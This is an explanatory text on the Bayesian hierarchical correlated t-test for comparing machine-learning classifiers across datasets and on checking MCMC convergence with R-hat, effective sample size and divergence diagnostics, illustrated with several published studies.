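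## The same classifiers in a hierarchical model that must be sampled

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and three co-authors, 2017) presents the hierarchical correlated t-test, which keeps the uncertainty of each dataset's result that the signed-rank test discards. It applies the Bayesian correlated t-test's model to each dataset and assumes that the true differences on all datasets come from a shared distribution.

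### The model, level by level

Let $\delta_i$ be the true mean difference on dataset $i$, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ the list of its 100 cross-validation differences. The bottom level of the model is

$$\mathbf{x}_i \sim MVN(\mathbf{1}\delta_i, \Sigma_i),$$

the same multivariate normal distribution as in the test for one dataset, with the correlation $\rho$ again fixed at 1/10. Each dataset has its own standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so a dataset with erratic folds says little about its $\delta_i$. Corani and colleagues justify the normal shape by the central limit theorem, since the accuracy on a fold is an average over its test examples. This is a weak argument for the smallest datasets. Contact-lenses has 24 examples, so each fold tests only two or three.

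The next level describes how the true differences vary across the population of datasets:

$$\delta_1, \dots, \delta_q \sim t(\delta_0, \sigma_0, \nu).$$

This is a Student distribution with centre $\delta_0$, scale $\sigma_0$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom. It is nearly normal when $\nu$ is above about 30. When $\nu$ is small, it has heavy tails, so a few extreme datasets have less influence on the centre. This matters a good deal when comparing naive Bayes with AODE. Naive Bayes loses by ten points or more on three datasets, which pulls the mean of the 54 measured differences down to −1.9 points, while the median is only −0.7. A normal distribution would have to shift and widen to fit those three datasets.

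At the top are the priors:

$$\delta_0 \sim U(-1, 1), \qquad \sigma_0 \sim U(0, 1000\,s_{\bar{x}}), \qquad \sigma_i \sim U(0, 1000\,\bar{s}),$$

$$\nu \sim Gamma(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \alpha \sim U(0.5, 5), \qquad \beta \sim U(0.05, 0.15).$$

Here $s_{\bar{x}}$ is the standard deviation of the mean differences across datasets, and $\bar{s}$ is the average standard deviation within a dataset. The prior on $\delta_0$ covers every possible difference between two accuracies written as fractions. An unbounded score such as log-loss would need a different prior. The upper limits for the standard deviations come from the data, which a strict Bayesian might dislike, but they are too high to matter. Using a factor of 100 instead of 1,000 gave the same posteriors.

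Corani and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to which of two gamma distributions from the literature they used as the prior on $\nu$. They therefore put priors on the gamma distribution's two parameters. The limits shown here come from Benavoli and colleagues, whose tutorial also presents the test.

### Why this posterior has no formula

The conjugate prior that gives the test for one dataset its formula does not help at the second level of the hierarchical model. To find the posterior of the population's parameters, the analyst has to average over all possible true differences on every dataset:

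$$p(\delta_0, \sigma_0, \nu \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\delta_0, \sigma_0, \nu) \prod_{i=1}^{q} \int L_i(\delta_i)\, t(\delta_i;\, \delta_0, \sigma_0, \nu)\, d\delta_i,$$

where $L_i(\delta_i)$ is the likelihood of the results on dataset $i$ after averaging over $\sigma_i$. As a function of $\delta_i$, it has the shape of a Student curve around the measured mean. The integrand is thus a product of two Student curves with different centres and widths. Such a product is not a Student curve, and its integral has no simple expression. With 54 datasets, the posterior contains 54 of these integrals multiplied together.

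The model has 113 unknowns: the true difference and standard deviation of each dataset, and the five parameters above them. MCMC can still sample from their joint posterior because it only has to compare the posterior's height at different points, and the unknown constant $p(\text{data})$ cancels in that comparison.

### Shrinkage, with the algebra

The model estimates all the $\delta_i$ together, so the results on one dataset affect the estimates for the others. Corani and colleagues work out the effect in a simplified version, in which the population is normal and all datasets share one known variance $\sigma^2$. The measured mean $\bar{x}_i$ then varies around $\delta_i$ with variance

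$$\sigma_n^2 = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If we also treat $\delta_0$ and $\sigma_0$ as known, the logarithm of the posterior for $\delta_i$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{(\bar{x}_i - \delta_i)^2}{2\sigma_n^2} - \frac{(\delta_i - \delta_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

The first term penalises values far from the measurement, and the second penalises values far from the population's centre. Setting the derivative to zero gives the most probable value:

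$$\hat\delta_i = w\,\bar{x}_i + (1-w)\,\delta_0, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_n^2}.$$

Statisticians call this pull towards the common average "shrinkage" or "partial pooling". When the datasets truly differ a lot and the measurements are precise, $w$ is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the measurement, but when the measurements are noisy, $w$ is close to 0 and the estimate moves towards the average. In practice $\delta_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are also unknown, so the model estimates them from all the datasets.

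In the full model, each dataset has its own noise and therefore its own amount of shrinkage. Suppose for illustration that the population has $\delta_0 = -1$ and $\sigma_0 = 2$, in percentage points. On squash-unstored, the standard error is 5.4 points, so the weight $w$ is about 0.12 and the measured difference of −5.6 shrinks to −1.6. On anneal, the standard error is about half a point, so the weight is 0.93 and the measured difference of −1.94 shrinks only to −1.9. The signed-rank test ranks squash-unstored far above anneal, but after shrinkage anneal has the larger estimated difference.

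The expected squared error also falls. The error of the shrunken estimate is

$$\hat\delta_i - \delta_i = w(\bar{x}_i - \delta_i) + (1-w)(\delta_0 - \delta_i).$$

The two parts are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error over the population is

$$w^2\sigma_n^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_0^2 = w\,\sigma_n^2,$$

which is smaller than $\sigma_n^2$, the error of the plain average, because $w$ is below 1.

A case with four possible outcomes shows where the gain comes from. Suppose half the datasets have a true difference of 0 points and half have a true difference of 2 points, so $\delta_0 = 1$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 1$. Each measurement is 2 points too high or 2 points too low with equal probability, so $\sigma_n^2 = 4$ and $w = 0.2$.

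| True difference | Measured | Squared error | Shrunken estimate | Squared error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

The mean squared error falls from 4 to 0.8, as the formula predicts. Shrinkage biases the estimates, which are now too high on average for the datasets at 0 and too low for those at 2, but it reduces the error from noise by far more than the bias adds.

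Statisticians already knew this result for independent measurements, and Corani and colleagues proved it for correlated ones. The population need not be normal, as long as the model's estimates of its mean and variance are about right. But the guarantee is for the average over datasets. In the example above, a rare dataset with a true difference of 6 points would get an estimate of about 2, which is much worse than the plain average. The Student distribution in the full model reduces this problem because its heavy tails shrink an extreme difference less when it is measured precisely.

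### From posterior draws to the next dataset

A researcher choosing a classifier for new data wants to know how the two will compare on a dataset that nobody has tested yet. Corani and colleagues answer this from the posterior draws:

1. Take one draw of $\delta_0$, $\sigma_0$ and $\nu$. It defines one candidate for the population of differences, $t(\delta_{next};\, \delta_0, \sigma_0, \nu)$.
2. Compute the areas of this distribution below −0.01, between −0.01 and 0.01, and above 0.01.
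3. Record which of the three areas is the largest.
4. Repeat for 4,000 draws, and report how often each area came out largest.

They apply the 0.95 rule to the three shares, but advise using it for simulations rather than for real case studies.

The paper illustrates the procedure with three draws, whose areas below, inside and above the ROPE are (0.08, 0.90, 0.02), (0.05, 0.67, 0.28) and (1, 0, 0). The largest area is inside the ROPE in two draws and below it in one, so the reported probabilities are 0.33, 0.67 and 0. The chances for the next dataset are instead the averages of the areas, which are 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. The second and third draws describe very different populations, and the first and second both leave some chance of a difference above the ROPE, but counting draws reduces that chance to zero. The same caution applies to the probabilities from the signed-rank test.

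When the difference between the classifiers varies widely from dataset to dataset, the probability of equivalence can be low even if the average difference is near zero. A wide distribution has little area inside a two-point ROPE, wherever its centre lies, so almost every draw is counted for one of the outer regions.

### Simulations with a known truth

To check the test on datasets where they knew the true difference in accuracy, Corani and colleagues generated each dataset from a model with a two-valued class and two features. One classifier used only the first feature and had a true accuracy of 90%. The other used only the second feature, which they tuned to give an accuracy of 90% plus $\delta_i$. They evaluated both classifiers with ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation and repeated each simulation 500 times.

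The first simulation tested the estimates for single datasets. The true differences clustered tightly around 0.5 and 2 percentage points, a two-peaked population that no Student distribution can match. The plain averages had a mean squared error of 0.00036 for any number of datasets. The hierarchical model's error was 0.00017 with five datasets, 0.00014 with ten and 0.00012 with 50. With 50 datasets, the model therefore reduced the root mean squared error from 1.9 percentage points to 1.1. A normal population with the same mean and variance gave nearly the same figures.

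This setting suits shrinkage very well, because the true differences had a standard deviation of only about 0.76 points, much less than the measurement error. By the formula above, an estimator given the population's mean and variance would have had an error of about 0.00005. Even using the overall average as the estimate for all 50 datasets would have given an error of about 0.00006. The model clearly improves on separate averages, but it shrank the estimates less effectively than it could have.

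To test the verdicts on whole collections of datasets, the experimenters drew the true differences from a Cauchy distribution (a Student distribution with one degree of freedom). They first centred it on zero and set its scale to a third of a point, so that about 80% of true differences lay inside the ROPE. The signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in about 5% of the runs, as it should. The hierarchical test's probability of equivalence grew with the number of datasets, and with 50 it exceeded 0.95 in about 70% of the runs. The hierarchical test never declared a difference in 500 runs, which is compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 0.6%.

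Next they moved the centre to half a point, which is still inside the ROPE. With 50 datasets, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in about 25% of the runs. The hierarchical test again produced no false findings of a difference, and it detected equivalence only slightly less often than before. The signed-rank test's rejections were correct, because the centre was not zero, but whether the centre is exactly zero is of little practical interest. Corani and colleagues treat these rejections as a defect of the test. A frequentist test with a one-point margin would have avoided many of them.

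The ROPE reduces power when the true difference lies just outside it. With 50 datasets and Cauchy distributions with a scale of one point and centres of 1, 2 and 3 points, the signed-rank test detected the difference more often than the hierarchical test did, especially near the edge of the ROPE. At 3 points the two had about the same power. At exactly 1 point, the hierarchical test gave a median probability of 0.56 to equivalence and 0.44 to a difference. Corani and colleagues call this sensible because the centre lies on the boundary, but that reasoning applies to a conclusion about $\delta_0$, not one about the next dataset. Half of that Cauchy distribution lies above the ROPE and only 35% inside it, so a practical difference was the most common outcome.

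All the Cauchy simulations give the hierarchical test an advantage, because the true population belongs to the family that the model fits. Another simulation in the paper removes it. This simulation compares linear discriminant analysis with a decision-tree learner on artificial datasets from three standard generating functions, where the linear method is better by two points on average. In each of 200 runs, the experimenters picked 36 settings of these functions and applied both tests to the results. The signed-rank test detected the difference in 28% of the runs and the hierarchical test in 27.5%. Shrinkage again reduced the squared error by about 60%.

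Both tests therefore missed a two-point average difference in more than 70% of the runs. Corani and colleagues argue that the posterior is still informative below the 0.95 threshold. In a further 11% of the runs, a practical win for the linear method was more than 20 times as probable as either alternative, and in another 33% it was more than three times as probable. These categories amount to lower thresholds, since odds of 20 over each alternative guarantee a probability of only 0.91, and odds of 3 guarantee only 0.6. Such probabilities may well be useful, but errors are likely to be more common at the lower thresholds. In 2% of the runs, the odds wrongly favoured equivalence.

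### The ten pairs again

Benavoli and colleagues ran the hierarchical test on the same five classifiers and 54 datasets as the Bayesian signed-rank test. The table shows the signed-rank test's most probable verdict beside the hierarchical model's three probabilities.

| First classifier | Second classifier | Signed-rank verdict | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
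| Naive Bayes | AODE | AODE, 0.897 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Naive Bayes | HNB | HNB, 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | J48 | J48, 0.768 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Naive Bayes | J48 grafted | J48 grafted, 0.815 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| AODE | HNB | equivalent, 0.956 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| AODE | J48 | AODE, 0.911 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| AODE | J48 grafted | AODE, 0.892 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
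| HNB | J48 | HNB, 0.966 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| HNB | J48 grafted | HNB, 0.955 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| J48 | J48 grafted | equivalent, 1.000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under the hierarchical test, neither of HNB's wins over the decision trees still meets the 0.95 threshold. The largest change is in AODE against J48, where the probability that AODE is practically better falls from 0.911 to 0.46. Equivalence is now slightly more probable than a win for AODE.

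Benavoli and colleagues attribute such gaps to the variability of the cross-validation results. The measured differences vary across datasets partly because the true differences vary and partly because of noise. The signed-rank test treats all of this variation as real. The hierarchical model removes the noise, which leaves a narrower distribution of differences with more of its area inside the ROPE. The probability of equivalence therefore rises for most of the pairs that were in any doubt. It stays near zero for naive Bayes against the decision trees, where the differences between datasets are probably too large for noise to explain.

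This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the two tests also differ in other ways. The signed-rank test classifies the average difference on two random datasets, while the hierarchical test classifies the difference on one, although the tutorial calls their inferences formally equivalent. This difference alone can turn a win into equivalence, as the sign test showed for naive Bayes against AODE. The Student distribution is also symmetric, so it cannot represent a long tail of losses on one side only. Corani and colleagues conclude that the real populations are not exactly Student distributions and suggest a more flexible model as future work. The published figures do not show how much of the fall from 0.911 to 0.46 comes from each source.

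The tutorial by Benavoli, Corani and colleagues contradicts itself on naive Bayes against AODE, both in the preprint and in the version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to the text, AODE is better "in almost 100% of cases", but the table gives 0.72 for AODE and 0.28 for equivalence. The table is easier to reconcile with the data, since the two classifiers were within a point of each other on half of the datasets. The figure in the text would be plausible for a test without a ROPE.

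### Three minutes per comparison

Corani and colleagues wrote the model in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian inference that runs the Markov chains automatically. One comparison with 50 datasets and 5,000 cross-validation differences takes about three minutes on a standard computer. The program was about ten times slower before they vectorised the likelihood, which lets Stan evaluate it for all datasets in one operation. It may be possible to speed it up further, because the likelihood depends on the hundred differences from each dataset only through their mean and standard deviation. A program could therefore reduce the 5,000 differences to 50 means and 50 standard deviations before sampling.

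For a typical paper, three minutes per pair hardly matters. Comparing all ten pairs of classifiers takes half an hour, after an experiment that trained 27,000 classifiers. The running time matters more when a test runs inside another algorithm. Feature selection, for example, repeatedly tests whether adding or removing an input improves a classifier, and racing drops weak candidates as results come in. Three hundred such tests would take 15 hours with the hierarchical model and less than five minutes with the signed-rank test. Benavoli and colleagues generally prefer the hierarchical model because it uses more of the data, but they recommend the signed-rank test for this kind of work.

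Software defaults can also change the running time and the conclusion. The version of the test in the Python library Verona requests 300,000 samples by default, compared with the 4,000 draws in the tutorial. Its default ROPE runs from −1 to 1, which suits accuracies in per cent. For accuracies written as fractions, it would contain every possible difference.

### Ninety-six models of student dropout

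Gardner and Brooks (2018), in *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success*, used the hierarchical test for many more comparisons, among 96 models that predict which students will drop out of an online course. The data came from 48 course sessions at the University of Michigan. They trained and tested every model with five rounds of two-fold cross-validation and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random dropout above a random student who stays. They then tested all 4,560 pairs of models with a ROPE of 0.01.

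The best model, a decision tree, had an average AUC of 0.901. The hierarchical test found three others practically equivalent to it, with averages between 0.897 and 0.899. Gardner and Brooks also applied the Nemenyi test, a frequentist procedure that compares average ranks and corrects for the number of models. It could not distinguish the best model from 18 others, including some with an AUC of only 0.75. It detected a difference in just 44% of all pairs.

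A shortlist of four models is more useful than one of 19, but the lists mean different things, because the test established equivalence for the four, whereas the Nemenyi test only failed to establish a difference for the 19. The Nemenyi test also discards the size of each difference in AUC, so it has trouble detecting even a gap of 0.15 when correcting for 96 models.

Gardner and Brooks are only partly right that the hierarchical model deals with multiple comparisons through shrinkage. The model pools the datasets within one pair of classifiers but analyses each pair separately, so it does not shrink the 96 models towards one another. Benavoli and colleagues mention a hierarchical model of many classifiers as future research, and rely on the ROPE to limit false alarms in the meantime.

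The reported running time is puzzling. Gardner and Brooks state that all 4,560 comparisons took less than ten minutes on a typical laptop, or about 0.13 seconds each. At three minutes each, they would take nine and a half days. Each comparison had only 480 differences instead of 5,000, but even a tenfold reduction would leave almost a day of computing. They also say that one comparison takes a few seconds, which implies several hours in total unless many ran in parallel.

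Researchers were still using the test in 2025. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) applied it to methods that combine several types of data, and *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) applied it to neural networks that represent molecules as lists of numbers. The molecular study repeated the analysis for a range of values of $\rho$. A conclusion that holds across the whole range does not depend on the heuristic. Each additional value requires another run of the Markov chains, which the analyst must check for convergence.

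## Getting the chains to converge, and knowing that they have

A Markov chain is a sequence of random values in which each value depends only on the one before it. In the hierarchical correlated t-test, each value, or draw, is a full set of the model's 113 unknowns. MCMC constructs the chain so that, as its length approaches infinity, the share of draws in each region of the posterior approaches that region's probability. An analyst who stops after a few thousand draws has to judge from the draws themselves whether they represent the posterior, because the software will print a probability for each verdict either way.

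### From the Metropolis step to the No-U-Turn Sampler

Let $\theta$ stand for all the unknowns, and let $\pi(\theta) = p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$ be the height of the posterior at $\theta$, leaving out the constant $p(\text{data})$. Random-walk Metropolis, the oldest of the algorithms, repeats three steps:

1. Propose a new point $\theta'$ by adding a random, normally distributed step to the current point $\theta$.
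2. Compute the acceptance probability $\alpha = \min\left(1, \pi(\theta')/\pi(\theta)\right)$.
3. Move to $\theta'$ with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise stay at $\theta$ and record it again.

The chain accepts every uphill move and some downhill moves. Suppose point B is twice as high as point A, and the chain proposes the move from A to B as often as the reverse. It accepts every proposed move from A to B but only half of those from B to A. Moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends twice as much time at B as at A, which is the correct ratio.

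It is hard to choose a good size for the proposed steps. The chain accepts nearly all tiny steps but barely moves, and it rejects nearly all large ones. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (Hamis, Forslund and colleagues, 2026) gives the best acceptance rate as about 44% for one unknown and 23% for many. Even a well-tuned random walk explores slowly with a hundred unknowns, because it proposes steps without regard to the shape of the posterior.

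Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the slope of the posterior to choose better proposals. It treats $U(\theta) = -\log \pi(\theta)$ as a landscape in which probable values lie in the valleys, and simulates a ball that rolls over it without friction. Each iteration gives the ball a random momentum $r$, follows its path for a while, and proposes the point where it stops. The total energy is

$$H(\theta, r) = U(\theta) + \tfrac12\, r^T M^{-1} r,$$

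where the mass matrix $M$ sets how readily the ball moves in each direction. A computer cannot follow the path exactly, so it takes $L$ short "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$ and recomputes the slope along the way. The chain then accepts the proposal with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \exp\left[H(\theta, r) - H(\theta', r')\right]\right).$$

If the path were computed exactly, the energy would stay constant and the chain would accept every proposal, so rejections come only from numerical error. One HMC iteration takes much more computation than one Metropolis step because it computes the slope for every unknown at every leapfrog step, but it can move the chain across the whole high-probability region.

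A path that is too short loses this advantage, and one that is too long brings the ball back to where it started. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) stops the path when it begins to double back, so the analyst no longer has to choose $L$. Stan uses a version of NUTS and tunes $\varepsilon$ and $M$ automatically during a warm-up phase, typically the first 1,000 iterations of each chain. Analysts discard the warm-up draws because the chain may still be moving away from its starting point and the sampler's settings are still changing.

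### Four chains and R-hat

A single chain can look stable while exploring only one part of the posterior, so analysts run several chains from different starting points and compare them. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four. Running four chains takes no longer than running one on a computer with four free cores.

R-hat makes the comparison numerical. With $M$ chains of $N$ draws each, let $\bar\theta_m$ and $s_m^2$ be the mean and variance of chain $m$ for one unknown, and let $\bar\theta$ be the overall mean. The within-chain and between-chain variances are

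$$W = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m^2, \qquad B = \frac{N}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\bar\theta_m - \bar\theta)^2,$$

and R-hat compares an estimate of the total variance with the variance inside the chains:

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W + \frac{1}{N}B}{W}}.$$

Take four chains of 1,000 draws with a within-chain variance of 1 and means of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The overall mean is 0.2, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.10. So $B = 1000 \times 0.10/3 = 33.3$, and

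$$\hat R = \sqrt{0.999 + 0.0333} \approx 1.016.$$

This R-hat is above the limit of 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend, but far below 1.1, the limit used since the 1990s. They abandoned 1.1 because they had seen R-hat fall below it well before the chains converged.

A disagreement of this size can change the verdict. Suppose the unknown is a difference in accuracy, measured in posterior standard deviations, and the edge of the ROPE is at 1.85. If each chain's draws are normally distributed, the probability of a value below the edge is 0.968, 0.960, 0.939 and 0.926 in the four chains. Under the 0.95 rule, an analyst would declare a result from either of the first two chains, but not from either of the other two or from the pooled draws, which give 0.948.

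Software refines the R-hat formula in two ways. It first splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that a steady drift within a chain appears as a difference between its halves. It also ranks all the draws together and converts the ranks to the scale of a normal distribution, because the original R-hat relies on means and variances, which are unstable or even infinite for heavy-tailed distributions. When Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains from a Cauchy distribution and shifted one of them by two units, the older R-hat stayed close to 1.

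The older R-hat also misses chains that have the same centre but different spreads. In another simulation, one chain had only a third of the variance of the others, as would happen if it failed to reach the tails, and the older R-hat again did not detect this. "Folding" fixes the problem by replacing each draw with its distance from the median before ranking, which turns a difference in spread into a difference in location. The rank-normalised R-hat is the larger of the values with and without folding, and it detected both problems.

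### How many draws the chains are worth

Successive draws from a chain resemble one another, so 4,000 of them usually carry less information than 4,000 independent draws. If $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws that are $t$ iterations apart, the effective sample size of a single chain is

$$ESS = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t}.$$

If the correlation between draws is 0.9 at one iteration apart, 0.81 at two and so on, the denominator is 19 and 4,000 draws are worth about 210 independent ones. The software also accounts for disagreement between chains. In the R-hat example, the variance of the four chain means was 0.033, whereas 1,000 independent draws per chain would have given about 0.001. Each chain was therefore worth only about 30 independent draws for estimating the mean.

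Chains may explore the centre of a distribution well and its tails badly, so Vehtari and colleagues report bulk ESS for the mean or median and tail ESS for the 5% and 95% quantiles. They recommend at least 400 for each, based on experience and simulation. This threshold is meant to make the estimates of R-hat and Monte Carlo error stable, but it does not ensure that the error is small enough for a particular decision.

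For a posterior probability $P$, the Monte Carlo standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{ESS}}.$$

With $P = 0.95$ and an ESS of 400, the standard error is about 0.011. Another run of the same analysis could easily produce 0.94 or 0.96, so whether the result meets the 0.95 threshold would depend on chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.0025 would take an ESS of about 7,600. The hierarchical test gave HNB a probability of 0.92 of being practically better than the grafted version of J48. If the 4,000 draws behind that figure were nearly independent, its standard error is about 0.004, and the failure to reach 0.95 is not due to chance. With an ESS of 400, the standard error would be 0.014, and the threshold would be only about two standard errors away.

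The ESS in this formula has to be the ESS for the event whose probability is being estimated. When the area beyond the edge of a ROPE is near 0.95, tail ESS is a good guide and bulk ESS can be misleading. For the hierarchical test, the analyst can code each draw as 1 if the chosen outcome is the most probable of the three and 0 otherwise, then compute the ESS of that sequence.

### Divergent transitions and the funnel

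HMC also has a diagnostic that random-walk samplers lack, the divergent transition. Where the posterior curves sharply, fixed-size leapfrog steps can take the simulated trajectory far from its true path, and the energy, which should stay constant, changes a lot. Stan reports a divergence when the energy error exceeds 1,000. A few divergences may be harmless, but a cluster of them often marks a region that the chains cannot enter.

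Hierarchical models are prone to such regions. Suppose the true differences are normally distributed with mean $\delta_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If $\sigma_0$ is 2 percentage points, the difference on each dataset can range over several points. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.1 points, every difference has to lie close to $\delta_0$, so the plausible range for each dataset is 20 times narrower. With 54 datasets, the plausible volume shrinks by a factor of $20^{54}$, or about $10^{70}$. The posterior is therefore shaped like a funnel, with a wide mouth at large $\sigma_0$ and a very narrow neck at small $\sigma_0$. A step size that suits the mouth is much too large for the neck.

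Chains that stay out of the neck overstate $\sigma_0$. In the hierarchical classifier test, this would widen the predicted distribution of the difference on the next dataset and make practical equivalence look less probable than it is. The risk is greatest for pairs of nearly identical classifiers, where small values of $\sigma_0$ are the plausible ones, and for noisy datasets. The problem disappears when the data measure each difference precisely and the differences vary clearly between datasets, because small values of $\sigma_0$ are then implausible.

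The usual repair is to rewrite the model in a non-centred form:

$$\delta_i = \delta_0 + \sigma_0 z_i, \qquad z_i \sim N(0, 1).$$

This describes the same population, but the sampler now works with $z_i$ instead of $\delta_i$. The plausible range of $z_i$ under the prior does not depend on $\sigma_0$, so the prior has no funnel. This non-centred form works well when the data are weak. But when the data determine each $\delta_i$ precisely, any change in $\sigma_0$ changes all the $z_i$, so the original form works better.

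An analyst can also make the steps smaller by raising Stan's target acceptance rate during warm-up from the default of 0.8 to 0.95 or 0.99. The chains can then go farther into the neck, but they need more leapfrog steps to cover the same distance. A tighter prior on $\sigma_0$ removes extreme parts of the funnel, but unlike reparameterisation and smaller steps, it changes the posterior and may change the verdict. The analyst therefore has to justify it on grounds other than convenience.

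### What good diagnostics leave open

These diagnostics use only the regions that the chains have visited. Suppose the posterior has two separate peaks and 90% of starting points lead to the first. All four chains will end up there with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. R-hat will then be close to 1, the ESS may be high, and the analyst will have no sign that the second peak exists. More chains and more widely scattered starting points reduce this risk but don't remove it.

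Convergence also says nothing about whether the program contains the model that the analyst meant to write. Simulation-based calibration tests this on artificial data:

1. Draw "true" values of the unknowns from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with those values.
3. Fit the model to the simulated dataset.
4. For each unknown, count how many posterior draws lie below the true value.
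5. Repeat many times, and check that every rank occurs about equally often.

The ranks should be uniform because, given the dataset, the true value is itself a draw from the posterior. If the true values rank near the top or bottom too often, the posteriors are too narrow, and if they rank near the middle too often, the posteriors are too wide. A lopsided pattern points to bias. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used 999 simulated datasets to check a Stan model of how closely language models' choices follow expected-utility theory. The ranks were uniform for each unknown, but the data only weakly constrained the beliefs and utilities because a change in one could make up for a change in the other, a trade-off that ranks for single unknowns do not reveal.

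The hierarchical classifier model would be awkward to check in this way. Its priors allow standard deviations up to 1,000 times the observed average, so most simulated datasets would contain impossible differences in accuracy. An analyst would first have to choose priors that generate believable data. The flat prior in the test for a single dataset is improper, so it cannot be sampled.

Even a correctly programmed model may describe the real data badly. A posterior predictive check simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the observed one on some summary. Helzner checked 20 fits on three summaries each, including how often the choices fell on the most common option. In all 60 comparisons, between 32% and 66% of the simulated datasets exceeded the real one, which gives no sign of a misfit. The check is lenient because it tests the model on the same data used to fit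 it, and it can only detect faults that the chosen summary reflects. For naive Bayes against AODE, a useful summary would be how lopsided the differences across datasets are, since the symmetric Student distribution cannot reproduce lopsidedness.

### Diagnostics from three studies of 2026

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) audits language models that grade other models' answers, testing whether a judge's rating changes when the judge can also see what other agents said about the question. Its hierarchical model estimates the quality of each answer, the severity of each judge and each judge's reaction to the extra context. One benchmark supplied 49,000 answers and 340,000 ratings from four judges, and the sampler worked on a hierarchy of this size only in the non-centred form.

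For the judges' reactions, the largest R-hat in any reported fit was 1.008, there were no divergences, and the lowest bulk and tail ESS were 374 and 607. The bulk figure, from 8,000 draws, is slightly short of 400, but this hardly matters for the conclusions. At that ESS, the Monte Carlo error of a posterior mean is about a twentieth of the posterior standard deviation, so it could only reverse the sign of an effect that was already indistinguishable from zero. The published figures don't cover the tens of thousands of underlying answer qualities.

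The sampler settings may explain part of the low ESS. The main fits limited each path to 127 leapfrog steps. A fit with a fifth judge and a subset of the data allowed up to 1,023 steps and used a longer warm-up and a higher target acceptance rate. Its lowest bulk ESS was 8,372 from the same number of draws, although the smaller dataset probably also helped raise it. An ESS can exceed the number of draws when successive draws tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean.

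Guerra and colleagues also tested whether the ratings measured what they were supposed to by giving the judges answers known to be correct. Without a reference answer, the judges rated only 73.3% of these as 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 97.5% when they had one. The average gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers was 1.59 points without the reference and 3.30 with it. So although the chains had converged, the ratings made without reference answers separated right from wrong rather poorly.

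In Helzner's study, 4 of the 20 fits had at least one R-hat above 1.01. The study's conclusions did not depend on any of the quantities that failed, such as the poorly determined beliefs and utilities. The parameter of interest, the sensitivity of choices to expected utility, passed in every fit. There were also 34 divergences across 12 fits, never more than 0.15% of the draws. Helzner refitted all 20 models with a target acceptance rate of 0.99 and twice the warm-up, and every divergence disappeared. The medians of the sensitivity parameter moved by at most 0.06 posterior standard deviations. The probability that GPT-4o's sensitivity falls as its output becomes more random went from 0.991 to 0.986 in one task and from 0.984 to 0.992 in the other. The refit is good evidence that the divergences had not distorted the results, and it was quick because each fit takes only seconds to minutes.

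The results were much worse in *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression*, a simulation study by Eguchi, Kawashima and colleagues (2026). They tested an R package that environmental-health researchers use to relate a yes-or-no outcome to a mixture of pollutants. The package uses a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, a generalisation of random-walk Metropolis, and they kept its default settings. Of 431 planned fits, 430 finished, but only 30 met all three criteria: R-hat of at most 1.01, bulk ESS of at least 400 and tail ESS of at least 400.

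The table shows the results for the main set of simulated datasets. Only the fits with 40 observations also selected variables.

| Observations | Median R-hat | Median bulk ESS | Median tail ESS | Fits that met all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.043 | 116 | 48 | 1 of 50 |
| 80 | 1.035 | 127 | 54 | 1 of 50 |
| 160 | 1.013 | 418 | 243 | 10 of 50 |
| 320 | 1.012 | 461 | 323 | 11 of 50 |

Longer chains helped only sometimes. For three datasets with 80 observations, one fit met the criteria after 50,000 iterations, and two of the three did after 100,000. The third still had an R-hat of 1.575 and an ESS of about 7. On data from the package's default generator, none of 40 fits met the criteria.

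The study also shows why analysts need both kinds of diagnostic. Of the 55 fits that passed on R-hat, 25 had too low an ESS, and of the 44 that passed the ESS criteria, 14 had too high an R-hat. The overall pass rate of 7% depends on the mix of scenarios that Eguchi and colleagues chose and comes from one model and one sampler, so it does not estimate how often Stan fails on comparisons of classifiers. The study does show, more generally, that a program can finish normally nearly every time and still produce unusable draws in most cases.

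### The price in computing time

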